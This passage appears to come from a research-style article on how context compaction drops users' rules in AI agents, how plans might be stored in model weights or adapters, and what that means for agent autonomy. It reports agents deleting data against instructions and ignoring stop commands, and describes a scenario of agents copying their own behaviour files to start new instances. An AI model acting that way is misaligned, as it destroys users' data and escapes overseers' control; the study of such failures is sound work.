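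Repeated compaction did less damage than the first summary would suggest. If every summary lost the same share of the remaining rules as the first, which dropped an average of 0.92 out of three, only 2.6% would be left after ten. The actual share was about 36%, which suggests that a rule that gets into the first summary tends to be copied into later ones. Some of the difference may come from averaging over models, since Opus 4.6 kept most rules and GPT-5.3-Codex lost nearly all of them. Still, the first summary is the one most worth checking, because later summaries can't copy a rule that it left out.

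Cheating in these runs began before the first compaction, so the experiment does not show that losing the rules made the agents cheat. An agent that was already breaking a rule may also have been less likely to restate it, so cheating may have caused some of the loss.

Real users' instructions show the same pattern. Salle and colleagues examined 44 recorded sessions with Claude Code and found 269 constraints that users had stated before a compaction. The summaries that followed kept 81% of them. They lost 6.2% of the feature requests, which describe what to build, but 35.9% of the instructions about how to work and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone.

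They attribute this to the model concentrating, when it writes a summary, on what it needs to continue the task. An agent can continue without a rule, though not correctly. Feature requests are also easier to recover than rules, because the half-finished product reflects them. Benchmarks hardly measure the loss of rules because they reward agents for finishing a fixed task with files on disk.

Weaker models lose far more. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, inserted instructions such as "do not delete any emails until I confirm" into long conversations and tested several ways of shortening them. On average, only 17% of the instructions survived. This figure is too low for the best current agents, since most of the summaries came from small open models and two of the methods, including one that kept only the last five turns, did not write summaries. GPT-5.4-mini,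 the strongest model in the test, kept between 6.7% and 98%, depending on the kind of conversation. Instructions about how to work survived least often in this study, and they were also among the most easily lost in the Claude Code sessions.

Instructions were much less likely to survive summarization when the context was long. In one set of agent conversations, about 90% survived at 10,000 tokens, and the share fell steadily as the context grew to 100,000. The summaries stayed about the same length, so a longer context left less room for each instruction. Calling an instruction important helped, raising survival from 24% to 38% with one model and prompt.

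### From a lost rule to a broken one

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, asked an agent running on the open-source software OpenClaw to go through her email. In a post reproduced by Willison (2026), she says she told it to suggest what to archive or delete and "don't action until I tell you to". The agent started deleting emails anyway. She told it several times from her phone to stop, but it continued, and she had to run to the computer to shut it down.

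*AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the agent had worked well on a small test inbox for weeks. Yue says her real inbox was big enough to trigger compaction, which lost her instruction. This is plausible, but neither her post nor the news report includes the summary that would confirm it. A lost instruction could explain the first deletions, but not why the agent didn't respond when she told it to stop.

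Wang and colleagues tested the first part of her explanation. They gave the open model gpt-oss-120b an inbox and a similar instruction, let the context grow to 100,000 tokens, compacted it and then told the agent to continue. In 100 sessions, the agent never deleted an email before compaction, but it deleted email in 30 of them afterwards. The summary omitted the instruction in 28 of those 30.

Compaction removed the instruction in 75 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 37% of the sessions where the instruction was missing and in 8% of those where it survived. This large difference shows that an incident like Yue's can happen in the way she describes. Losing a rule does not always lead an agent to break it, since the agent may have other reasons to be careful or may never face the relevant choice.

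*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) measured the effect across more models and rules. Each scenario gave the agent a rule, then some harmless work, then a request that would break the rule. The study covered seven models, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini, and 1,323 episodes in seven conditions. With the rule in the full context, no model broke it. After a single compaction, the models broke it in 30% of episodes, ranging from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5. Agents that were never given the rule did what it prohibited in 47% of episodes, so after compaction many agents behaved as if they had never been given it either.

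Whether an agent followed the rules depended more on the summary than on the model that acted on it. GLM-5.1 broke the rules in 7% of trials when it continued from its own summaries and in 53% when it continued from DeepSeek's. The experiment had only 15 trials for each combination, but a larger set of episodes supports the result. In those episodes, agents never broke a rule that was still in the summary, but they broke 38% of the rules that were missing from it. Context length alone did not cause the violations in these tests, since GLM-5.1 followed the rule in an uncompacted context of 5,900 tokens. An agent may still drift from its goal over much longer runs without compaction.

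Chen deliberately used very short summaries, so these percentages do not measure how often deployed agents break rules. The models broke the rules in 7% of episodes when the limit was 300 words and in 28% when it was 15 words. The summary of a month-long migration would probably be far longer than 300 words, although it would also have more to cover. Compaction also happens many times in such a job, and in a separate test with four consecutive rounds, violations rose from 0% to 78%.

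After compaction, violations of rules specific to an organisation, such as a $100 limit on purchases or a ban on emailing outsiders, rose by 50 percentage points. Violations of rules that matched norms the models hold from training, such as not revealing a customer's social security number, rose by only 6 points. Compaction can remove text from the context but doesn't change the dispositions in the weights, so it mainly threatens the rules that make one deployment different from another. It can also increase an agent's discretion without anyone deciding that it should, because an agent that has lost the instruction "delete nothing until I confirm" may no longer stop to ask.

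### Keeping rules out of the summary

Whether a rule survives compaction depends largely on where it sits in the context. In a test with three models, Chen placed the same rules in different parts of the context before compacting it. Violations did not increase when the rules were in the system message, which the harness left unchanged. They rose by 50 points when the rules came from the user, by 45 when they came from a memory entry and by 33 when they came from a tool's output. The memory entry was part of the history that the harness summarised. Rules in a memory file that the harness reloads from disk should hold up much better, because the summary never replaces the file.

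Keeping part of the conversation word for word can also help, depending on which part is kept. Violations stayed at 0% when the harness kept the oldest message, which contained the rule, and reached 38% when it kept only the most recent ones. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* explains how developers can keep recent turns word for word. This protects the step the agent is working on but would not protect a rule the company gave on day 1.

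A more general solution is for the harness to store the rules separately and put them back after every compaction. When Chen did this, violations returned to 0% for all seven models. The rules took up about 47 tokens, less than 0.5% of a 10,000-token context. Restoring them did not make the agents too cautious. In a separate test, agents completed 99% of the permitted actions, compared with 90% when the rule was somewhere in the full context. Chen also found that someone who can place text in an agent's context can make rules more likely to disappear, which is another reason to store them separately.

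Wang and colleagues used a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, to list the standing instructions in a conversation, reading only the user's messages. The harness then attached the list to each summary. Between 90% and 95% of the instructions survived, depending on the type of conversation. When another model had to choose between two possible responses, it followed the instructions 93% to 96% of the time with the list and about 54% without it, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

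Restoring a lost rule after compaction does not always correct the agent's behavior. In the inbox experiment, repeating the instruction in the first message after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. One likely reason some deletions remained is that the rest of the summary had changed too. At least one summary described the task as deleting promotional and spam emails, when the user had only asked for suggestions, so the rule to wait conflicted with the task description. The model was also fairly weak, and a stronger one might have noticed the conflict. For the migration, the company should therefore store the goal in its original words along with the rule.

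A stored rule can also outlast its purpose. On day 30, the company confirms that the agent may delete the old tables. If it confirms this only in the chat, the next summary may omit the confirmation while the harness still reloads the rule "delete nothing until I confirm". The agent would then wait for permission it already has. This is a much safer failure than deleting too early, but it would delay the migration until someone updates the file.

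## Plans held in weights: how a released model can be updated

The company can lift its rule about deletion by removing a line from a file. A model's weights contain no such line, so putting a rule or plan there normally requires training the model until it behaves as if it had read one. Each round of training can change millions of numbers, none of which stands for the rule alone.

### Gradient updates and adapters

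Most training consists of one small calculation, repeated many times:

θ′ = θ − η∇L(θ)

θ is the weights before the update and θ′ the weights after it. L is the loss, a number that measures how badly the model does on some examples. When a model learns to predict text, the loss for one token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct token, which is 2.3 for a probability of 10% and 0.7 for 50%. The gradient, ∇L, lists how fast the loss would rise if each weight rose slightly. The update moves each weight in the opposite direction, by its gradient times the learning rate, η. For example, a weight of 0.50 with a gradient of 2 and a learning rate of 0.01 becomes 0.48.

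This calculation works on examples and can't use an instruction directly. To train a model to wait for confirmation before deleting tables, the company would need examples in which waiting is the right output.

Updating every weight of a large model takes a lot of memory, so developers often use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. It leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them, called an adapter. Where the original model uses a matrix W, the adapted model uses:

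W′ = W + BA

Suppose W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, which makes 16.8 million values. At rank 16, A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns, and B has 4,096 rows and 16 columns. Training then changes 131,072 values, or 0.8% of the number in W, but the adapter can change the matrix's output in at most 16 independent directions.

With 2 bytes per value and one such matrix in each of 60 layers, an adapter would need about 16 MB. The keys and values for a 500-token plan took 120 MB in the previous section's hypothetical model. If a plan is hard to keep in an adapter, lack of storage is probably not the reason.

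Adapters are also easy to undo, because removing one restores the original model exactly, though the model may still behave in unwanted ways while the adapter is attached. Ordinary fine-tuning, by contrast, can change all of the model's own weights. *ReasonCACHE* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter Llama model this way on mathematics problems substantially lowered its scores on three tests of general knowledge and common sense.

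### Routes into the weights

Researchers have developed several ways to keep training a model after its release. These methods differ in what they change, what data they use, and how often they run.

| Route | What changes | What the update learns from | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test-time training | Some of the layers | The text the model is reading | About every 1,000 tokens |
| Turning documents into adapters | An adapter | A document or a past session | Once per document |
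| Self-written training data | The weights or an adapter | Examples the model writes for itself | After new material arrives or the context fills up |
| Nested Learning | Groups of components | Incoming text | At a different rate for each group |
| Reinforcement learning from use | Usually weights that many users share | Signs of whether a run went well | Whenever the developer trains a new version |

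Test-time training comes closest to giving an agent a memory in its weights that is updated as it works. In *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025), Tandon, Dalal and colleagues built a model whose attention covers only the latest 8,000 tokens. As it reads, the model predicts each next token, measures its error and updates some of its weights, so earlier text can still affect predictions after leaving the attention window. The updates change only MLP layers, which process each token separately, and only those in the last quarter of the network's blocks. Each of these blocks also has a second MLP layer that stays fixed, which protects what the model learned before release. The model also trains on its own output once it has written enough to fill a batch.

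Such updates help little unless the model has been prepared for them. During the original training, Tandon and colleagues therefore had the model update itself while reading each text, as it would in use, then adjusted its starting weights so that these updates would help more. At 3 billion parameters and a context of 128,000 tokens, their model predicted text slightly better than a standard model with full attention and ran 2.7 times as fast.

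The test-time training model was far worse than the standard model at remembering details. In a test that hid a passkey in 128,000 tokens of text, the standard model found it 99% of the time and the test-time training model 6% of the time. The latter's 8,000-token attention window covered 6.25% of that text. At 64,000 tokens, the window covered 12.5% of the text and the model found the passkey 13% of the time. The same design without test-time training scored 7% and 13%, so the updates apparently added nothing to exact recall, though they did improve the model's general predictions. A migration agent with this kind of memory might get better at writing queries for the company's database while forgetting the instruction to skip table 117.

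Doc-to-LoRA is built to store particular facts. It starts from context distillation, which trains a model without a document to give the answers it would give with the document in its context:

minimise KL( p_θ(y | x, c) ‖ p_θ′(y | x) )

Here c is the document, x a question and y an answer. KL measures how far apart two probability distributions are and equals zero when they match. Distilling each document separately is slow. In *Doc-to-LoRA*, Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026) trained a second network to produce an adapter directly from a document. Producing an adapter took less than a second, compared with more than 100 seconds for ordinary context distillation with generated questions. On SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages, a 2-billion-parameter model with the adapter reached 82.5% of the score it got with the passage in its context.

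Other researchers have since extended the idea. *RPMem* (2026) compiles an agent's past sessions into adapters, and the generator in *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) produces the adapter weights for all layers together instead of one layer at a time.

*Doc-to-LoRA Analysis* (Derehag, 2026), an independent test, found serious weaknesses. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model scored 0.882 when it read a single passage as text and 0.755 when it used an adapter instead. When the adapter led to a wrong answer on a question the model could answer from the text, the answer matched that of a different question about the same passage 46% of the time. The adapter had stored some of the content but often did not link it to the right question. With eight documents, only one of them relevant, the model scored 0.870 when it read them all as text and 0.198 with the usual method of adding the eight adapters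 together.

A model can also write its own training material. SEAL, published by MIT researchers in 2025, has a model rewrite new information as training examples and then trains the model on them. Through reinforcement learning, the model gradually learns to write examples that lead to better answers after this training.

Ren, Luo and colleagues (2026) apply a similar idea in the middle of an agent's task with TMEM, a system described in *Scaling Self-Evolving Agents via Parametric Memory*. When the context is full, the agent writes questions and answers about the task so far, including plans and events, and a short round of training stores them in an adapter. The harness then clears the context without keeping a summary. On questions about long chat histories, a 4-billion-parameter model using TMEM gave the exact answer 25.5% of the time, compared with 23.2% when it kept summaries and 17.8%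 when it looked up stored notes. Further reinforcement learning added about five percentage points.

The form of the training examples made a large difference. On the same benchmark, TMEM scored 41.2 on a more lenient measure when it trained on questions and answers, 35.4 when it trained on a summary, and 10.4 when it trained on the raw text. An agent that trained on its own raw log would probably remember little of it.

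Google's Nested Learning, published in late 2025, has different parts of a model learn at different speeds. According to IBM, fast components deal with the immediate context, slower ones capture more stable patterns, and deep layers remain mostly fixed. Google's prototype, Hope, predicted text better than a standard transformer and several alternatives. Gabe Goodhart, an AI architect at IBM, said that spreading updates over time may reduce forgetting, but that the results do not solve it.

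Reinforcement learning from use is the update method closest to ordinary commercial practice. Cursor, which sells a coding tool, already trains on live use. The developer collects many users' runs, scores them by signs of success such as whether a user kept the agent's changes, and makes the actions in successful runs more likely. *Beyond Static Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives the formula for PPO, a common algorithm for this kind of training. PPO calculates the ratio of an output's probability under the new weights to its probability under the old ones, and removes the incentive to move that ratio beyond a set limit. The limit applies to one round of training, so many rounds in the same direction can still change the model a lot.

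### Why new learning damages old learning

The gradient formula also explains catastrophic forgetting. Suppose a model has learned an old task and now takes one small step of training on a new one. The loss on the old task becomes approximately:

L_old(θ′) ≈ L_old(θ) − η ∇L_old(θ) · ∇L_new(θ)

The last term multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the products. If both tasks need similar changes, the sum is positive and training on the new task also improves the old one. If they need opposite changes, the sum is negative and the old task gets worse. If they mostly depend on different weights, the sum is close to zero and training on the new task does little harm to the old one.

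In the blog post *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, Andrew Lampinen notes that gradients from different tasks overlap less in wider networks, which helps explain why large models forget less than small ones. He also points out that developers train language models in a series of very different stages, which would not work if each stage erased what the model learned in the previous one. Some apparent forgetting is shallow, because the earlier layers often still contain information about an old task, and retraining the output layers can recover it.

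Forgetting remains a problem when a model is updated repeatedly. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) wrote four batches of 500 facts into a model one after another, using a method that limits how far each weight can move. After the last batch, the model retained 31% of its original recall of the first. It also learned less from each new batch, with scores of 50.9%, 42.7%, 35.8% and 29.7% as it learned them. This decline in learning is partly specific to the method, because the updates gradually used up the movement it allows.

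The most direct remedy is replay, which mixes examples from earlier training with the new ones. The loss then includes the old task, so it penalizes updates that damage performance on that task. Replay needs storage, and Chen, Sun and colleagues warn that keeping users' data for replay can raise privacy problems. Stephanie Chan's slides, *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2026), list replay, larger models and adapters as reasons why catastrophic forgetting is less of an issue than it was.

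Another remedy makes it costly to change important weights. Elastic weight consolidation, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, adds a penalty to the loss:

L = L_new + (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here θᵢ* is the value of weight i after the old task, Fᵢ estimates how much that task depends on it, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. *Context Channel Capacity* (2026) compared eight methods on a standard exercise in which a small network learns to recognise handwritten digits a few at a time. Networks trained with elastic weight consolidation or a similar method still forgot a lot, while those given a signal about which task they were doing forgot nothing. A digit recogniser is much simpler than a language model, but the result shows that protecting the right weights may not be enough if the network has no signal about which task it is doing.

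Giving each task or batch of experience its own adapter avoids overwriting altogether, but the system then has to choose the right adapter. *Continual Self-Improvement with Lightweight Experiential Latent Memories* (2026) reports that an agent solving competition mathematics problems gained nothing in online use from a library of such adapters. The agent chose the same three adapters in about 72% of cases. In earlier tests, the one it chose most often had made no difference, the second had helped with a single problem, and the third had made results worse. Using all the adapters at once is subject to the interference that Derehag measured.

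Chan notes that most current solutions work for a single step but do not accumulate. An adapter trained in March, for example, does not automatically become a better starting point for one trained in April.

### Learning from context and learning from training

A fact can be in a model's weights and still be less usable than the same fact in its context. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, gave Gemini 1.5 Flash the same invented information in context and through fine-tuning. In one test, the sentences named a fictional celebrity and then described that person, and the model had to pick the right name from a description. It was almost always right with the sentences in its context and almost always wrong after fine-tuning on them. The fine-tuned model tended to pick names it had seen in the answer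 position during training, regardless of the question.

The gap was smaller in other tests. When the facts belonged to a larger network of facts about invented animals and objects, fine-tuning alone led to some correct reversals, probably because other sentences supported the same conclusion. Some inferences were hard both in context and after fine-tuning, such as working out the properties of a category from the single fact that it belongs to a larger one. Longer contexts also made the model perform worse, so for the largest sets the researchers put only an eighth of the documents in context.

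Plans depend heavily on this kind of flexibility. An agent might learn in training that the invoices come after the customer tables. If a customer table then fails, the agent has to work backwards to infer that the invoices must wait. A model with the plan in its context would very likely make that inference. A model that had only been trained on a sentence stating the order might complete that sentence perfectly and still start on the invoices.

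Lampinen and colleagues improved fine-tuning by having a model rephrase and reverse the training sentences and draw conclusions from several documents together, then adding the results to the training data. Fine-tuning on this larger set was often as good as having the information in context, and sometimes better. This agrees with TMEM's poor results on raw text, because the reasoning a model would otherwise do while reading has to happen before training, which takes extra compute. The experiments used Gemini 1.5 Flash, which is now an old model, so the size of the gap between fine-tuning and context may have changed.

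Context during training may also reduce forgetting. Chan presented new results on this hypothesis in *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting*, a talk at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. The proposed mechanism is that useful context helps a model infer more accurately which task it is doing, so training can change the weights in a more targeted way. For example, if a model trains on the company's dates with a note in its context that this company puts the day first, the note already accounts for much of what is unusual about them. Without the note, training would change the model's general handling of dates more. The digit experiment fits this idea, since the networks that forgot nothing were the ones that had a signal about the task. Chan claims in the title only that context *can* mitigate forgetting, without specifying by how much.

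Tasks learned in context can also interfere with each other. *Understanding Generalization and Forgetting in In-Context Continual Learning* (2026) shows in a theoretical model that later tasks in a shared context can distort the answers to earlier ones, and more so when the tasks are similar. A longer context reduces the effect of noise but does not remove the distortion. The information about the earlier task is still in the context, but the model relies on it too much or too little. An agent that had just moved invoices might therefore handle credit notes slightly wrongly, even with correct notes on both.

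### What weights can hold

Weights suit content that stays true for a long time and applies to many runs. In *An evolutionary perspective on modes of learning in transformers*, Ku, Griffiths and Chan compare learning in weights to genetic evolution, which adapts a species to stable features of its environment over generations. They compare learning in context to the adjustments an animal makes during its life when conditions change quickly. Van de Ven, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that an AI system that keeps adapting needs both kinds of learning, linked by a modular memory.

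A skill such as writing a correct query and a disposition such as counting the rows after each copy both pass this test easily. Even the outline of a plan can pass. Devstral-small's bug-fixing routine did, presumably because much the same routine had worked on many bugs during the model's training.

The plan for one migration also needs a record of what the agent has done, and that record changes after every table. Pooled training tends to lose this kind of information. If 10,000 companies contribute equally to an update, the gradient is an average of 10,000 gradients. A lesson that appears in most of them survives the averaging, but a fact that appears in only one is weighted by a ten-thousandth, and gradients from other companies may partly cancel it. Large models can sometimes memorise rare details anyway, but an agent couldn't rely on that.

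Speed is a less fundamental obstacle. Test-time training already updates the weights more often than most project plans change, and Doc-to-LoRA writes an adapter in less than a second. But these faster methods lose or mix up details. *Prosaic Continual Learning*, a forum post, argues that runtime updates today usually cause catastrophic forgetting or are very small, and that context and memory files can replace them for most practical purposes. Recent experiments with adapters are somewhat more encouraging about storing facts, but they don't yet justify abandoning the files.

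### The migration with nightly updates

Suppose the developer retrains the shared weights every night on all its customers' runs, and the migration agent keeps no notes. By day 7, the agent may be slightly better at moving databases in general, but it probably won't know which of this company's tables it has already copied. If the training did store that fact, it would also expose the company's project records to other customers' agents. The stored record would be out of date as soon as the agent copied another table.

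The company could pay for nightly updates to a private copy of the model. This solves the problems of averaging and leaking, but the agent still has to replace old records with new ones. After the update on day 6, it should no longer treat table 241 as the next one, but it should still follow the rule against deleting anything. The usual methods for preventing forgetting help little here because they preserve old content whether or not it is still true. Replaying the log from day 5 would teach the model again that table 241 comes next. Someone would have to separate the old examples that still hold from those that don't, which a text file listing the current state would do by itself.

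Thirty updates are also many more than the four in *In-Cell Learning*. If learning kept declining at the same rate, the model would score less than 1% on the thirtieth batch. A less restrictive method would probably do better, but the company would need evidence that the model could store the last week of its migration as easily as the first.

Nightly training would suit the company's habits much better than the progress record. The company's date format, the names of its systems and the way its staff like errors reported stay the same for all 30 days and also matter for the next project. A mistake in one of these is annoying but usually easy to notice, whereas a mistake in the progress record could lead the agent to copy invoices twice.

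### The migration with an adapter of its own

An adapter that belongs to this one agent can follow its work much more closely. In the most ambitious version, the agent would work like TMEM, training its adapter whenever its context filled up and keeping no text. It would depend on a memory that gave exact answers to about a quarter of the questions in Ren and colleagues' tests. The tests used small models answering questions about conversations, and summaries did slightly worse under the same conditions. But unlike a summary, a progress log lets the agent look up table 117 and read the exact entry.

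It would be safer to keep the log as text and make a new adapter from it after each change, which Doc-to-LoRA is fast enough to do. The agent could then answer questions about its progress without reading the log each time, though based on Derehag's results, it would sometimes give another table's status when asked about table 117. The text would remain the authoritative record, and the adapter would be a copy used to save tokens.

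The savings may be small. Derehag tried this arrangement in a commercial memory system, turning each user's long-term notes into a single adapter and leaving records of individual events as text. This reduced the number of memory tokens per request by only 14%, from 10,159 to 8,736. Accuracy was 39.1% with the adapter and 39.0% with everything as text, but this is limited evidence that the adapter can replace the written notes, because accuracy was still 37.6% when the long-term notes were left out altogether. The questions had four options, so guessing would give 25%.

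Making a separate adapter each day would avoid rebuilding the whole memory, but by day 8 the agent would have eight of them. Adding adapters together caused the collapse in Derehag's factual tests. Scaling each one down raised the score there from 0.198 to only 0.301, although it worked much better in the commercial system. In *Latent Merger*, Yang, Kang and colleagues (2026) combine the documents before the second network turns them into weights, which keeps the result at the size of one adapter. They report consistent improvements over merging the finished weights. The fixed size is convenient, but 30 days of records must then fit in the space previously used for one.

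The rule about deletion is a better candidate for an adapter than the log because it is short and stays the same until the company confirms. Charakorn and colleagues suggest standing instructions, such as safety prompts, as a natural use of their method. Compaction could not remove the rule, because the rule would no longer be in the context. However, the company can check a rule in a file by reading it, whereas it would have to test an adapter by asking the model questions or watching what the model does. *Always-On Agents* also points out that updates of this kind leave no record of where a change came from. On day 30, someone would have to detach the adapter, and if it also held the company's date formats, the agent would lose those too.

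## Whether the place where a plan is held changes autonomy

Problems like these suggest that an agent becomes more autonomous when its plans move out of text and into weights. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. An agent's autonomy grows with how long a plan steers it unaided and with how hard the plan is to change.
2. A plan in context is finite, readable and easy to delete.
3. A plan in weights lasts by default. At present nobody can read it off the weights or remove it cleanly.
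4. So moving plans from context into weights makes agents more autonomous.

Each premise is true of some agents and false of others.

### What a lasting plan does for autonomy

The first premise covers time without human input and resistance to redirection. It leaves out discretion, which seems right, because a 40-step checklist gives an agent the same choices whether the checklist is stored in a file or in an adapter.

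The link to the other two parts of autonomy is weaker than the premise suggests. A plan can last for a year in an agent that never acts alone for more than an hour, because the harness controls when the model runs and when it must wait for approval. "Hard to change" can also mean either hard to delete or hard to override with an instruction. GPT-5.6 Luna's habit of looking up record A first survived deletion but gave way to a contrary plan, while Devstral-small's bug-fixing routine survived both.

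An agent with a trained habit like Luna's is easy to redirect while the new instruction stays in its context. If compaction drops the instruction, the old behaviour can return, because compaction doesn't change the weights that hold the habit. This is probably the best reason to think that holding a plan in weights matters for autonomy.

### Text can outlast the model that wrote it

A plan kept in a memory file could outlast the weights that produced it. In *Prosaic Continual Learning*, HunterJay gives a rough budget for an agent with a million-token context window. If the current task needs 500,000 tokens, the other 500,000 are free for short notes that load every time. At ten tasks a day and 1,000 tokens of notes per task, that space lasts 50 days. HunterJay expects a newer model to be available by then, which would compress the notes and continue from them.

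Text doesn't always stay readable, either. HunterJay suggests training models to write better notes by rewarding them when later instances do well with those notes and penalising length, but concedes that this could make the notes dense and hard for people to read. People already can't read OpenAI's compaction items or the activations in a Cartridge. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, a post in a series on agents that keep learning, notes that stored activations may correspond to a specific text, as they do in Cartridges. If someone has kept that text, people can compare the activations with it. If an agent wrote activations straight into its memory, there would be no original text to compare them with.

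Deleting a file is easy only for someone who knows where all the copies are, and a plan written as text is small enough to copy easily. A 500-token plan takes up about 2 kilobytes, while the weights of a model with 70 billion parameters, at 2 bytes each, take up 140 gigabytes, or 70 million times as much. The same post describes a scenario called personality self-replication, in which agents copy the files that define their behaviour and start new agents with those files in context. An agent could do this without stealing any weights. The post generally favours learning through text, but it says text may be the more dangerous option in this case. The copies would still need a model to run on, so the agent would also have to get hold of an account or a machine.

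### How permanent weights are

A frozen model keeps what it learned in training but can't add a new plan to its weights. A model that its developer updates every night gradually loses old material, as the one in *In-Cell Learning* did. So the updates that would put new plans into the weights would also gradually erase old ones, unless the developer keeps training the model on the old plans.

A developer that keeps checkpoints can remove a plan from a model's weights by restoring the exact weights from before the plan arrived, and a user can remove one by detaching the adapter that holds it. But both methods also remove other things the model has learned. If a shared model picks up a bad plan and the developer notices a week later, restoring the earlier checkpoint discards a week of learning for every customer. Even then, the plan may remain, because an agent that wrote it into a file in the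 meantime will find it there again.

Training the plan out of the model would be more selective but less certain to work, because forgetting is often shallow and the plan might be hidden rather than erased. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* also describes loss of plasticity, in which earlier learning makes a network worse at learning later tasks. If that happened here, the model would need more training to learn a replacement plan than it needed to learn the first one.

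The effect on autonomy also depends on who wants to change the plan. The company that runs the migration can edit a file, but only the developer can restore a checkpoint of a shared model. Moving a plan into shared weights would therefore make the agent harder for the company to redirect, but leave it fully under the developer's control. Whether that counts as more autonomy depends on whether autonomy means independence from the company or from the developer.

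The best-supported claim is that nobody can read plans from a model's weights. Researchers have found a planned rhyme in a model's activations, but they knew what to look for and found it while the model was running. No comparable method can list the plans in a model's weights after a night of training.

### In-context learning as an implicit weight update

A more radical objection is that context and weights are not really different, because reading a context has the same effect as a small round of training. The simplest version of this result is in von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*. Suppose the context contains N examples, each an input xᵢ with its answer yᵢ, and the model has to predict the answer for a new input x. One way to do this is to train a linear model, which multiplies the input by a weight matrix W. If W starts at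 zero, a single training step on the squared error gives:

W₁ = (η/N) Σᵢ yᵢxᵢᵀ

W₁x = (η/N) Σᵢ yᵢ(xᵢ·x)

The second line is the trained model's prediction. An attention layer without the softmax, the step that turns the scores into shares adding up to 1, calculates the same thing if each xᵢ is a key, each yᵢ (scaled by η/N) is a value, and x is the query. The layer gives the same answer as a model trained for one step, but its own weights don't change.

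When von Oswald and colleagues trained small attention-only models on problems of this kind, the models either matched this construction or behaved very similarly. The researchers expected the construction to explain only a limited part of how full transformers learn in context.

Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, described in-context learning in real language models as implicit fine-tuning and reported that it behaved similarly to explicit fine-tuning on real tasks. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, disagreed. They found that in LLaMa-7B, an ordinary pretrained model, in-context learning and gradient descent differed in their sensitivity to the order of examples and in how they changed the model's output probabilities. They also objected that earlier experiments had used models trained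 specifically to learn in context, and that the theoretical constructions needed weights unlike those of real language models.

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, avoided most of these restrictions by proving something different. In a transformer, the output of an attention layer goes into an MLP layer, which starts by multiplying it by a weight matrix W. Let a be the attention output for some token without the context, and a_C the output with it. Now change the weights by:

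ΔW = W(a_C − a)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

Then (W + ΔW)a = Wa_C. As long as a is not zero, the changed layer without the context produces exactly the same output as the original layer with it. The full theorem covers a stack of such blocks. In a ten-layer model trained on linear regression, the two calculations differed by about one millionth. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues, 2025) extended the result to blocks like those in Google's Gemma models, provided that certain intermediate values are not zero.

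As an example with single numbers, suppose W is 3 and a token has a = 2 and a_C = 5. With the context, the layer outputs 3 × 5 = 15. Without it, the layer needs a weight of 7.5 to output 15. For another token with a = 4 and a_C = 5, the weight needed is 3.75, so no single weight works for both tokens. Dherin and colleagues conclude the same about transformers in general. The equivalent update depends on the token, so one fixed change to the weights usually can't reproduce a context exactly, though it may come close. They combined the updates for up to 100 inputs into a single "thought patch", which approached the accuracy of the full context on new inputs, but only in a one-layer model doing linear regression.

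The theorem holds for any prompt and even for a network with random weights, so by itself it can't show that a model *learns* from its context. Dherin and colleagues also point out that writing the updates as gradient descent is partly just algebra, since any series of weight changes can take that form. Their evidence that the updates resemble useful training comes from experiments on regression problems.

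The bigger limitation for the question of autonomy is that the computer never calculates or stores the implicit update, so nothing of it remains once the harness deletes the context. The theorem therefore shows that some change to the weights could produce the same next token as a written plan, but it does not show how long the plan would last or how anyone could remove it. It also gives a way to turn a context into a weight change, but no way to turn a trained plan back into readable text.

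### Four properties that may matter more than location

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* mostly sorts updates by properties other than location: whether people can read an update (legible), whether it can take the agent only a limited distance from the tested version (bounded), and whether many instances receive it (shared). All three are matters of degree. The post also recommends *reversible* updates, meaning updates that the algorithm holds back until a monitor has approved the output the model would learn from. In the table below, "reversible" also covers updates that can be undone afterwards.

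| Where the plan is | Legible | Bounded | Reversible | Shared between instances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long context | Yes, unless the harness encrypts it, but often too long to read in full | By the window and the session | Yes, by deleting text or starting again | No |
| Memory file | Yes, if the notes stay in plain language | In how much loads at once, but not in how long it lasts | Yes, if someone finds every copy | With every instance that loads the file |
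| Activation store | Not directly, though some stores correspond to a source text | By the size of the store | Yes, by deleting the store | With every instance that loads the store |
| Personal adapter | No, though its training text may be readable | In the kinds of change it can make, but not in their size | Yes, but detaching it removes everything it holds | Normally no |
| Shared weight update | No | Only if the developer limits the total change | By the developer, for all customers at once | With every instance of the new version |

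These four properties affect how easily people can redirect the agent more directly than where the plan is held does. Someone who can read a plan may notice a problem before the agent acts on it, and a reversible update gives them a way to fix it. Sharing multiplies the number of agents that need fixing and lets values spread between instances. The harness, rather than any of the four properties, sets how long the agent runs without human input.

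Boundedness is the weakest of the four as the table presents it. The table limits tokens, file sizes and ranks, but people want to limit behaviour. Adding the single line "the owner has confirmed the deletion" would change what the migration agent does more than adding a thousand lines about date formats. The implicit update in the numerical example more than doubled the weight, from 3 to 7.5, even though Dherin and colleagues' formula always gives a matrix of rank 1, the lowest possible for a nonzero change. A developer could test the agent again after each update, but then the testing would do more to limit behaviour than the limits in the table.

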